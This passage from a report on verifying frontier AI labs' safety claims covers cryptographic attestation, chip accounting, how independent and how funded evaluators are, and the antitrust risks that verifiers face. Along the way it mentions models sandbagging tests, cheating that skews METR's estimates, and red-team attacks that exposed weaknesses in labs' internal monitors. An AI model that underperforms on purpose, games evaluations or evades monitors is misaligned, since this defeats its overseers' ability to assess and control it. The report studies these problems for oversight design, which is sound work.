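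The verifier doesn't have to repeat the arithmetic to notice this. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the verifier picks a point at random from a billion billion and checks that the values there fit, a false record has at most a one in a trillion chance of passing. The lab also mixes in random numbers, much as A mixed in its 700, so that the values it discloses reveal nothing about the weights. (Real systems combine several such checks and don't always use polynomials in this way.)

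The verifier has to trust the mathematics and the proof software, but not a chip manufacturer or cloud company. A similar proof for training could show that the committed weights result from running stated code on committed data. The lab would have to prove every step of a calculation that may have run on thousands of chips for months.

Even zero-knowledge proofs about single answers are still too slow for routine use. Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower than their enclave. If that means a factor of 100, a run that took the enclave 15 hours would take about two months with proofs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that, of the two ways to prove what a model did, only attestation is fast enough for use at scale. The trials with Anthropic and Google both used enclaves, so zero-knowledge proofs have no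 comparable record with AI labs.

### A genuine test of the wrong thing

This cryptography can prove that a stated test ran on a stated model, but not that the test was any good or that the lab has no other model. A dishonest lab would have little reason to forge an attestation if it could get a real one for a weak test or a harmless model.

A test's quality is harder to judge when its questions are secret. Outside experts can't criticise questions they haven't seen, and the lab can't be sure that the test measures what the verifier claims. Harack and colleagues propose "meta-evaluations", which are ways to show that a private test does what the verifier says it does. For example, the verifier could run it on two models, one that experts know to be dangerous and one they know to be safe. The test is useless if it doesn't distinguish the two. Success would be encouraging, but a new model may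 be dangerous in some way that neither of the old ones was. Harack and colleagues concede that such checks may never be perfect.

A model may also hide its abilities by answering badly on purpose, and an enclave would still certify the low score. Better tests, such as ones that examine the model's internal activity, may catch some of this, but that is a problem for AI research that a signature cannot solve. Baker and colleagues add that somebody has to decide whether a technical rule, such as a limit on computing power, serves its purpose.

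A lab can also choose what to submit. Trask and colleagues mention a developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best one's score. An attestation for that score would have been genuine. The labs could require every attempt to go into a public log, but the log would cover only attempts made through the official system, so a lab could test versions elsewhere first.

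Schnabl and colleagues partly solve the problem of the substitute model. In their design, the lab also serves its customers from an enclave, which won't run a model whose hash doesn't match the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audit result, so a customer could detect a switch. But rivals often care most about promises concerning training and internal use, where the lab is its own customer and has no reason to report a violation.

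Verifying that evaluations are authentic is only one of three goals in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The others are locating the computers used for AI and verifying that known computers aren't running a large training job.

### Looking for models that nobody declared

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips for months, so the usual proposal for dealing with undeclared models is to account for all the chips. Baker and colleagues divide this into four checks: whether the lab did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the lab used its known chips for anything else, and whether it has chips that nobody else knows about.

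Random spot checks could answer the first question without exposing everything. In Harack and colleagues' scheme, the lab's computers produce commitments to the code and data they are using. The verifier chooses what to inspect only afterwards, when the lab can no longer change its records. The lab then brings the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments, run the verifier's secret tests and release only the results.

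A verifier could pick 100 chip-hours at random from a month's total and ask the lab to account for the work done in each. If a disguised training run took up 3 per cent of the chip-hours, the verifier would have about a 95 per cent chance of sampling it at least once. If the run took up 0.3 per cent, the chance would fall to about 26 per cent. The verifier would also have to recognise the run, because a lab might construct data that make forbidden training look like something else. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an unsolved problem.

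To find unreported work on known chips, the verifier could install power meters and compare the readings with the declared jobs. But chips don't always run efficiently, so a lab could declare 8 million chip-hours for a job that needs 6 million, blame poor programming, and use the other 2 million for unreported work. The verifier would need to estimate how efficiently the job could have run, and doing this reliably is another open problem.

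Hidden chips are even harder to monitor, because verifiers can't attach a meter to chips they haven't found. Baker and colleagues would rely on records of who owns AI chips, whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. They don't know how well these would work. How well a whistleblower scheme works, for instance, depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

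A lab that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be caught. If the first three checks would each catch 90 per cent of violations and the search for hidden chips would catch 40 per cent, the lab will hide its chips and face about a 40 per cent chance of being caught. More cryptography in the first three checks wouldn't change that. A lab could also split its violation. If the limit is 10,000 chips, it might misuse 6,000 known chips and hide another 6,000, staying below the limit in each check while exceeding it overall. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

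These proposals mostly concern agreements between countries, and companies may be easier to watch. A lab has to buy or rent its chips, often from suppliers that also serve its rivals, and pay for them from accounts that a financial auditor sees. Unlike a country, it can't hide them on a military base. But its rivals have no intelligence agencies, so they would depend on suppliers, employees and governments to find anything the lab didn't disclose.

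The system would also take time to build. Harack and colleagues think the monitoring devices could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, but that verifying rules for whole data centres would take a few years of serious effort. Using a separate facility also adds to the detection lag, because a lab could break the rules for some time before anyone there examined the data.

As chips and training methods improve, the computing job that a verifier has to find keeps shrinking, until it can go unnoticed among ordinary work. Harack and colleagues also cautiously assume that labs will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce a fixed limit indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most capable models, so that others have time to prepare defences before the same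 abilities become cheap.

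## Can a verifier stay honest when the firms it checks pay it?

Even if a verifier's tools protect secrets well, people still have to choose what to test, judge doubtful results and write the report. Those people need salaries, and the labs have most of the industry's money. A verifier that depends on a lab for money has an incentive to go easy on it. The strength of that incentive depends on how many labs the verifier serves and who can dismiss the verifier.

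### Five clients or one

In this invented example, an intermediary earns 50,000 euros a year from each of a cartel's five members and expects the work to last ten more years. One member offers it a bribe to hide 500 tons of extra sales. At 35 euros a ton, as in the earlier example, the member gains 17,500 euros, so it would offer at most that. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the others find out and end the arrangement, the intermediary's expected loss is a tenth of its 2.5 million euros in future fees, or 250,000 euros, so it should refuse.

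Now suppose an auditor earns the same 50,000 euros a year from a single firm. An honest report that angers the firm could cost the auditor all 500,000 euros of future work. A false report, with the same one-in-ten chance of ending that work, would cost it 50,000 euros on average, so an auditor that cared only about money would lie.

AC-Treuhand's fees came from all the members, so it had little reason to favour one producer, but it owed nothing to the customers who paid the higher prices. An intermediary like this loses every client if an honest finding breaks up the group, so it may be tempted to play down a breach. If all the members want less checking, they can buy less of it, as the heat-stabiliser producers did when they dropped their audits.

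A verifier that served all the labs could likewise treat them fairly and still accept a safety standard too low to protect everyone else. The last two rows of the table are proposals.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can end it | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | An auditor hired by one firm |
| METR at a single lab | METR's donors | The lab | An auditor with no fee to lose, but still in need of the firm's consent |
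| METR's 2026 exercise with four labs | METR's donors | Each lab, for itself | A cartel's intermediary without the fees |
| A fund run by the labs | All the labs | The labs together | A cartel's intermediary |
| A fund run by a regulator, which also assigns the verifier | The labs, through a levy | The regulator | The pollution audits described next |

The White House accord lets each company find its own auditor or evaluator, so by itself it does not move the labs away from the arrangement in the first row.

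### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit yearly audits to the state regulator, and the plants studied hired private firms to do them. Plants could often buy an audit for less than it cost to take the readings, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them. Prices were this low even though the rules already looked strict. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams needed new certificates every two years, and it could lose its certification for false reports.

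In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new audit rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
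| Payment | By the plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | From a central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that affected the auditor | A random 20 per cent of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29 per cent | About 6 per cent |

Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat measurements. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Late in the second year, the researchers also sent them to plants under the old rules to compare the two groups. Under those rules, many of the auditors' false figures were just below the legal limit, where they probably drew less attention than very clean readings would have.

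Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year. The improvement persisted when the researchers compared each firm's audits under the two sets of rules, so it did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, this would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties, including having their electricity cut off.

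The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, auditors paid a higher fee could still take bribes. Repeat measurements do less good if plants still choose their auditors, because auditors can then win business by being known as lenient. The scheme also lasted only two years, and the researchers assigned the auditors and raised the money themselves. A permanent scheme would need somebody equally disinterested in charge, and plants would have longer to find ways around it.

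### What can be measured twice

AI verification could also use random assignment, a central fund and a fee that covers the cost of the work, provided there were enough evaluators to assign. The Gujarat experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people evaluate the safety of frontier AI full time, mostly in a handful of specialised organisations, so a random draw could assign experts on deceptive models to assess a biological risk.

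Repeat measurements would only partly work for AI. A saved AI model is in one way easier to retest than a factory chimney, because its weights stay the same. But the engineers in Gujarat followed a standard procedure, and AI evaluators don't yet have one. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how METR counted cheating, so two honest teams could easily disagree. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that testing whole systems or groups of agents instead of single models adds more sources of variation.

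A second team of verifiers can reread a lab's logs if nobody has altered them. But on whether the lab was right to judge a risk acceptable, the second team can only form its own judgement, and disagreeing with the first team wouldn't prove that the first team had been dishonest.

Spot checks would also deter an evaluator much less because there are so few labs. If each plant or lab has a 20 per cent chance of a second visit, an auditor that falsifies its reports on ten plants has an 89 per cent chance of facing at least one, while an evaluator that does the same for two labs has only a 36 per cent chance. A second team would therefore have to recheck most of the important findings.

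Gujarat's regulator could also act on a bad report. A truthful report on an AI lab may change little if no authority can penalise the lab and its rivals don't respond.

### Donations, fees and free computing

METR is funded mainly by donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Some of its money is public. The UK AI Security Institute is among its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

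As of August 2026, METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. If the deepest kind of audit cost $5 million a year per lab, this money would cover six labs for more than two years, although METR has other plans for it. For METR at least, access may now be harder to get than money.

METR does accept free tokens for using the labs' models, and describes the amount as significant. It uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a lab stopped providing them, METR's costs would rise, so it isn't completely financially independent of the labs.

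Apollo Research, by contrast, says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, at least until the field has better ways to fund evaluators. It refuses payments that depend on the outcome, and it accepts no grants or investments outside the contract from organisations it evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules remove the crudest conflicts, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator with a fixed fee may still worry about getting the next contract.

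Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture could easily survive without Anthropic's fee, but a harsh report might also damage the joint business.

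Donors can create a different kind of dependence. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, lists in *Our funding* a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from a single philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving. A large donor could influence which risks its grantees study, but it would have less reason than a lab to want a clean report on one company.

### Who can end the access

Fear of losing access can influence evaluators even when they take no fee from a lab. METR and Redwood Research said they stood by their findings on the attack on Hugging Face and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

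Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Two people familiar with the negotiations said that as recently as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Ten days later, Anthropic announced terms under which METR can publish without Anthropic's permission.

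A lab can also influence an evaluation by choosing the people involved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and selects the employees they may speak to. NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. That could discourage employees from telling Apollo anything embarrassing about the company. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

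Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank, unlike an AI lab, can't remove the people who examine it.

### Secrets that move with people

The labs worry that evaluators will pass their secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having lab employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. An observer from the lab would make a private interview impossible. The ban would make it harder to compare labs, especially if it applied to whole organisations rather than just individuals.

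Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that other METR researchers, even those on other Anthropic projects, can't see the work of METR's team at Anthropic. Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture from the team, because the evaluators may work for other companies too. If METR sets up a similar restriction at OpenAI, it may have all the evidence needed to compare the two labs without anyone being allowed to see both sets.

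The labs have good reason to be careful. METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring by attacking it, then ran a similar exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. A thief who obtained the notes from both could learn how to evade the monitors at two leading labs.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see what it writes. Staff must avoid casual remarks such as "no lab has anything close to this", because people may take them as hints about unreleased models. Even saying that METR doesn't have access to a particular model can reveal confidential information by elimination. According to the policy, staff could also easily slip up by betting on prediction markets about things METR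 may have inside knowledge of.

METR has had two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In May, METR (2026) says, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information leaked in either case, and it later increased its spending on security.

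*ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* explains that METR, which Barnes founded, has to compete directly with the labs for staff because it needs people who understand current safety research. An evaluator who hopes to join a lab next year may not want to offend it, and one who does join will remember what he saw at its rivals, which passwords can't protect. People also move from labs to verifiers, as Miles Brundage did when he left OpenAI, where he was an adviser, and later became head of AVERI. The tension between being close to the industry and being independent of it came up in Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*.

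Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between labs and auditors in either direction. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. An evaluator with $2 million in a lab's shares would lose $100,000 if a critical report lowered the price by 5 per cent. But many of the best-qualified people own such shares or have recently left a lab, and strict rules would exclude them from an already small field. The paper suggests giving people who recently left a lab narrow technical jobs under someone else's direction.

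### Remedies and their costs

If labs pooled their fees, a lab could no longer punish an auditor by withholding payment. Brundage and colleagues mention an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, and payment by insurers or large customers, but they don't recommend any of them because the evidence is so limited. If the labs ran the fund, they could still agree to hire the cheapest or most lenient auditor. Insurers would have a financial reason to want accurate reports, though perhaps not about disasters too large for any policy to cover.

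If a regulator assigned the auditors, labs could not choose their own, and the Gujarat experiment supports combining assignment with pooled fees. This would work less well if the evaluators changed every year. The Gujarat auditors visited a plant for about three days a year, while METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to answer one question. Longer assignments would let a team keep using what it had learned, though it might become friendly with the company. A more serious objection is that a government unwilling to restrain the industry could appoint a regulator that picks lenient auditors. Formosa Deportiva reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

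Having a second team repeat the checks would make it riskier for an evaluator to slant its findings, but that team would need access too, and every additional person who sees a lab's secrets could leak them. The risk of a leak is lowest for tests that the second team can rerun in an enclave on a saved model.

Liability would penalise evaluators for bad work. Auditors in Gujarat already risked losing their certificates, but 29 per cent of readings were still false passes, probably because hardly anyone checked. Excessive liability could also drive away honest evaluators. Suppose an evaluator charges $1 million, owes $50 million if it misses a serious breach, and has a 5 per cent chance of missing one despite careful work. Its expected liability is $2.5 million, so it should refuse the job or write a report so hedged that nobody could rely on it. Penalising only negligence or dishonesty would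 be fairer, but someone would have to prove that the evaluator had been negligent or dishonest.

A public body can do the checking without the labs' money, and a law could give it access that the labs can't withdraw. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, though its American counterpart has much less. But governments have their own stake in the result. They may want their country's labs to win, or want the most dangerous capabilities for their own armed forces. Two American labs might both accept an American agency as fair, but a Chinese lab would have little reason to and would probably want its own inspectors present.

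## When does the law treat an intermediary as part of an unlawful agreement?

A verifier that works for several rivals itself takes a legal risk. For a long time it was unclear whether Europe's ban on cartels covered an outsider that helped competitors collude but sold nothing on their market. AC-Treuhand argued in court twice that the ban did not cover such outsiders, and lost both times.

### A fine of 1,000 euros

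In December 2003 the European Commission fined AC-Treuhand 1,000 euros for its part in the organic-peroxide cartel. The Commission said it had kept the fine low because pursuing consultancies was a new policy, and warned that firms which organised or helped cartels should expect "very heavy sanctions" from then on. AC-Treuhand asked the Court of First Instance to annul the decision, although the case must have cost it far more than the fine.

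The European treaty prohibits "agreements between undertakings" (roughly, businesses) that restrict competition. AC-Treuhand argued that only a party to the restrictive agreement could break this rule, and only if it competed, bought or sold on the affected market. The peroxide producers had signed the 1971 contract among themselves, so AC-Treuhand said it had at most been their accomplice. Criminal codes in Germany, France and several other countries distinguish between committing an offence and helping with one, but European competition law had no separate rule for helpers. AC-Treuhand argued that fining a helper would therefore break the principle of no punishment without a law.

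AC-Treuhand could also point to cases the Commission decided between 1983 and 1994 about steel rolls, polypropylene, low-density polyethylene and cartonboard. Consultancies handled the cartel members' data in these cases, and the Commission penalised none of them. The consultancy in the polypropylene case was Fides, AC-Treuhand's predecessor. AC-Treuhand added that the consultancies in the steel-roll and cartonboard cases had attended more of the illegal meetings than it had.

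One contrary precedent was the Commission's 1980 Italian cast glass decision, which found that a consultancy broke the competition rules by actively helping a cartel. AC-Treuhand argued that the decision was wrong and that the Commission had quietly abandoned it from 1983.

The Court rejected these arguments in 2008. It pointed out that the ban already covered agreements between, for example, a manufacturer and its dealers, so the parties did not all have to trade on the same market. It shared the Commission's concern that cartels could otherwise evade the ban by hiring "specialists in the provision of collusive services". It thought the 1980 decision gave a professional consultancy enough reason to take legal advice. The Commission's later leniency could not change what the treaty prohibited, and even in the polypropylene case the Commission had condemned the data exchange that Fides ran.

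The Court found one fault in the investigation. When the Commission first wrote to AC-Treuhand in February 2003, it failed to tell the firm that it was itself under suspicion. But AC-Treuhand conceded at the hearing that earlier notice would not have changed the outcome.

### The two conditions for liability

Under the 2008 judgment, an outside firm shares liability for a cartel if it meets two conditions:

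- It contributed to carrying out the cartel, even in a minor or passive role. A small role can reduce the fine but does not remove liability.
- It intended to contribute to the members' common aims. It must have known about their anti-competitive conduct, or have been able to foresee it reasonably, and have accepted the risk.

The press summary from the Court of First Instance (2008) says that a consultancy "may be fined for complicity". In its reasoning, the Court went further and treated the consultancy as one of the offenders rather than as a helper in a separate category.

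The Court applied the test to firms whose work and expertise mean they must recognise collusion and can make a "significant contribution" to it. A caterer who serves lunch at a cartel meeting usually fits neither description, although the first condition looks broad enough to cover one. AC-Treuhand fitted both, since it calculated the deviations from the quotas and kept the cartel's founding contracts in its safe.

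The Court also confirmed that silence can count as approval. A firm that goes along with an illegal plan encourages the others unless it publicly distances itself or reports them to the authorities. If the labs start discussing prices at a meeting about safety tests, an evaluator should therefore object and leave, and preferably put the objection in writing.

### Two larger fines and Wahl's objection

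The Commission's next fines were much larger. In 2009 it fined AC-Treuhand 174,000 euros for each of the two heat-stabiliser cartels, according to Lexgo's *Judgment of 22 October 2015. AC-Treuhand AG v European Commission*. The lower court, by then renamed the General Court, dismissed AC-Treuhand's challenge on 6 February 2014, according to MLGTS's *Court of Justice confirms that consultancy firms that facilitate anti-competitive practices* (2015). The firm appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

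Before that court decides a case, an independent adviser called an Advocate General may propose a ruling. In May 2015 Advocate General Nils Wahl recommended annulling the Commission's decision. He reasoned that firms restrict competition by removing the pressure they would otherwise put on one another. AC-Treuhand neither made nor bought heat stabilisers, so it had no such pressure on the producers to remove. In his view, a wish to punish helpers did not justify stretching the treaty's words to cover them.

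Wahl's reading fits the usual economic idea of competition better than the Court's. If AC-Treuhand had refused the work, the number of companies selling heat stabilisers would have been the same. But his approach would have left a cartel's auditor outside the ban even if the cartel could not have worked without the auditor.

On 22 October 2015, the Court of Justice disagreed with its Advocate General and found nothing in the treaty that limits the ban on anticompetitive agreements to firms active on the affected market. AC-Treuhand had known what the producers were doing, and the purpose of its services was to help them do it. The Court distinguished these from peripheral services unconnected with the restrictions on competition. The European Commission welcomed the ruling, noting that it was the Court's first judgment on facilitating cartels and that AC-Treuhand's service contract was itself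 an illegal agreement.

A verifier's own contract could therefore be unlawful even if every task in it is ordinary audit work. Counting tons, checking invoices and counting chip-hours are lawful in most settings. Whether they are lawful in a particular case depends on the purpose of the work and whether the verifier knows that purpose.

### What Icap had to know

AC-Treuhand could hardly deny knowing about the cartels. The case of Icap, a London broker, was less clear. Traders at several banks colluded, usually in pairs, to move the yen LIBOR to suit their investments. Banks set this interest-rate benchmark by submitting estimates of their borrowing costs. Icap's brokers sent other banks misleading predictions of the rate and used their contacts to influence what those banks submitted. In February 2015 the Commission fined Icap about 15 million euros for helping six of these cartels.

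In *Icap v Commission* (2017), the General Court annulled the finding that Icap took part in one of the six cartels, because the Commission had not proved that Icap knew, or should have realised, that a second bank was involved. A trader who asks a broker to push the rate up may be acting alone, in which case the broker would be helping with manipulation but would have no reason to think that competitors were acting together. The Court upheld the findings on the other five cartels at least in part.

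The Court also cancelled all the fines, because the Commission had not properly explained how it calculated them. The usual calculation starts with a firm's sales on the affected market, and a facilitator may have none. The Court of Justice upheld this result in July 2019.

An evaluator could rely on the part of the case that Icap won if it tested one lab's security for the lab's board and did not know that the board shared the report with rivals, but not if it compared five labs' conduct at their joint request.

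### Passing information through a third party

Competitors can also break the law without agreeing on quotas or prices, because exchanging sensitive information may be enough. In its horizontal guidelines of June 2023, the European Commission treats exchanges through a third party much like direct ones. It considers some exchanges so likely to help collusion that it need not prove they had any effect. These include exchanges of information about current production capacity, business strategy, future prices, and future product features that matter to customers.

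Old, combined or public data are safer to share. Firms that need to share more sensitive data can give it to a trustee or a "clean team", a small group who take no part in day-to-day commercial decisions and promise to keep the information confidential.

American authorities once gave firms more precise limits. They wrote a "safety zone" for surveys by health-care providers, which other industries also used. The Justice Department withdrew it in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did the same that July. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains that under those guidelines, the agencies would not challenge a collaboration if the firms together had no more than 20 per cent of each affected market.

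These withdrawals removed a promise not to sue but did not make any exchange illegal. Firms now have to judge the risk themselves. The agencies began work on new guidelines in February 2026 and were still revising them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

Leading AI labs would have had trouble qualifying for the safety zone anyway, because it required at least five contributors to each statistic, with none accounting for more than a quarter of it. Three equally large labs would have failed both requirements, since each would have accounted for a third. Even five labs would have fallen outside the zone if one of them accounted for 30 per cent of the total.

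Agri Stats, an Indiana company, is the closest recent American parallel to AC-Treuhand. It took data on prices, output and costs directly from the accounting systems of chicken, pork and turkey processors, and sent the processors detailed reports on the industry. Restaurants and grocery chains could not get the reports. The Justice Department sued Agri Stats itself in 2023, alleging that the exchange had helped processors raise prices and coordinate how much meat they produced.

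The parties announced a settlement in May 2026, days before trial, and a Minnesota court gave it final approval in September (Clough, 2026, *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement*). The table lists the settlement's main terms, as described in Duane Morris' *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement with Data Consultant* (2026), alongside the two sets of official guidance.

| | Age of data | Detail | Access for customers | Status |
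|---|---|---|---|---|
| US safety zone for surveys | More than three months | At least five contributors, none above 25 per cent | Not required | Withdrawn in 2023 |
| Agri Stats settlement | At least 45 days on average, and 90 days if the data reflect production decisions | Combined figures, no firms' names or rankings | Any interested US buyer can purchase the reports | Approved in September 2026 |
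| EU horizontal guidelines | No fixed limit, but older is safer | Combined figures are safer | Public data are safer | Adopted in June 2023 |

Agri Stats also has to report to a monitor for seven years. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026) calls the settlement "a slap on the wrist". In Common Dreams' *'Stinks of Rotting Meat'*, the antitrust lawyer Basel Musharbash objects that the settlement merely lets the big retailers and distributors see the figures too. The case ended without a trial, so no judge decided whether the government was right, and the terms don't bind other data firms.

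Customers can also sue. In November 2026 an Illinois judge approved about $90 million in settlements that turkey buyers reached with six producers and Agri Stats (Wood 2026, *Turkey Buyers Get Final OK For $90M In Price-Fixing Deals*).

RealPage, the rent-software company, agreed in November 2025 to settle a similar government case. Under the proposed terms, its software could no longer use competitors' current non-public data to set rents, and any non-public competitor data used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. The Justice Department proposed another settlement in the same enforcement action in the third quarter of 2026, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

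Two federal appeals courts have also ruled on shared pricing software. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) argues that both rulings depended on whether the software pooled rivals' non-public information. On this reading, a claim can go ahead if the software pooled that information, and fails if it worked on each client's data separately. Mayer Brown adds that many products fall in between. In Britain, the competition authority began investigating in February 2026 whether large hotel chains had exchanged information through a shared data provider.

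These rules are a poor fit for an agreement between AI labs, because the agreement would need recent facts about each named lab. In the earlier example of a growing lead, rivals had three months to detect a breach. A 90-day delay like the one for Agri Stats would use up nearly all of that time.

### A verifier that publishes pass or fail

Suppose five labs let the same verifier run safety tests on each model they release, and the verifier publishes "pass" or "fail" for each one. This carries the least legal risk of the three cases, because customers learn the results when rivals do and the results include no prices or plans. The Justice Department let an Agri Stats subsidiary keep selling its price reports because they were less detailed and anyone interested could get them.

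Each lab could also hire the verifier separately. Holland & Knight note that embedding evaluators in a lab does not require competitors to coordinate. If testing reveals a vulnerability that affects several labs, the verifier could probably warn them all. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if firms designed the exchange properly.

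If the verifier published a "pass" for an unreleased model, rivals would learn that a launch may be near. The verifier could avoid this by waiting until the launch, but rivals would then learn nothing about models that a lab used only internally.

The labs could also use the tests to keep newcomers out. If the tests cost $1 million and cloud companies refused to host models that hadn't passed, a small developer might have to give up. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Opening the tests to all developers, charging a reasonable fee and allowing appeals would help answer that complaint.

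The labs' legal position would be much weaker if they agreed not to make their models safer than the test required. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to reduce emissions by more than the law required. A safety standard should therefore be a minimum that each lab is free to exceed.

If the labs also agreed not to sell any model that failed, they would be jointly restricting what customers could buy. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that agreement would be lawful. A narrow rule against models that help people make biological weapons would be easier to defend than a vague rule against models that are too capable.

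### A verifier that passes on training schedules

Suppose the verifier privately tells each lab when its rivals plan to start and finish training. Lab A had meant to release a model in May because it feared that Lab B would launch first. It learns that B will not finish training until July and can't launch before September. A can wait until August and keep charging the same price for its current model. Customers then wait three more months for the new model, although A and B never agreed to delay anything.

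Competition authorities worry most about this kind of information, because it is recent, private and concerns a named firm's plans. Under the EU guidelines, sharing it could count as disclosing business strategy or future product features, and the Commission might not have to prove that the disclosure harmed customers. An American court would usually weigh the effects of the exchange. If the schedules helped the labs carry out an agreement to slow down, the court would have to judge that agreement too. The Mondaq article says that exchanges about subjects such as release timing and training investment come closer to breaking the law than ordinary threat-sharing does.

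The verifier could reduce the risk by limiting what it reports. "B has not exceeded the agreed limit since June" reveals less than "B will start a large run on 1 March". The verifier could also report only to safety staff who have no say over launches or prices, but this would be hard to arrange if a lab's chief executive had to decide both whether rivals were keeping their promises and when to release the next model.

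A lab's liability would also depend on whether it knew what the verifier was doing. In *VM Remonts* (2016), a case about bids for a Latvian food contract, the Court of Justice considered when a firm is responsible for an outside contractor that helps its rivals collude. If the contractor is truly independent, the firm is responsible only if it knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. This is close to the test for AC-Treuhand, applied to the client instead of the consultant. A lab would have a good defence if its verifier leaked its schedule without permission, but not if the lab had been reading its rivals' schedules every month.

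The verifier would find it harder to defend itself, because its only contribution would be to pass on the schedules, and it could hardly claim not to know they were commercially sensitive.

### A verifier that polices an agreed pause

Suppose instead that the labs agree to stop certain training for six months and pay a verifier to count chip-hours and report any lab that breaks the agreement. This is the closest of the three cases to AC-Treuhand's work for the peroxide producers. Checking a lawful pause should be lawful too, but if the pause is unlawful, the verifier may also be liable, even if its figures are accurate.

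American courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal *per se*, meaning illegal regardless of their effects. Examples include price-fixing and agreements whose only purpose is to limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight write that a safety motive is unlikely to save a pause that a court treats as illegal *per se*.

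In the nearest precedent, the National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would make buildings unsafe. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because the antitrust laws do not let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling may prevent courts from weighing a safety benefit against a loss of competition.

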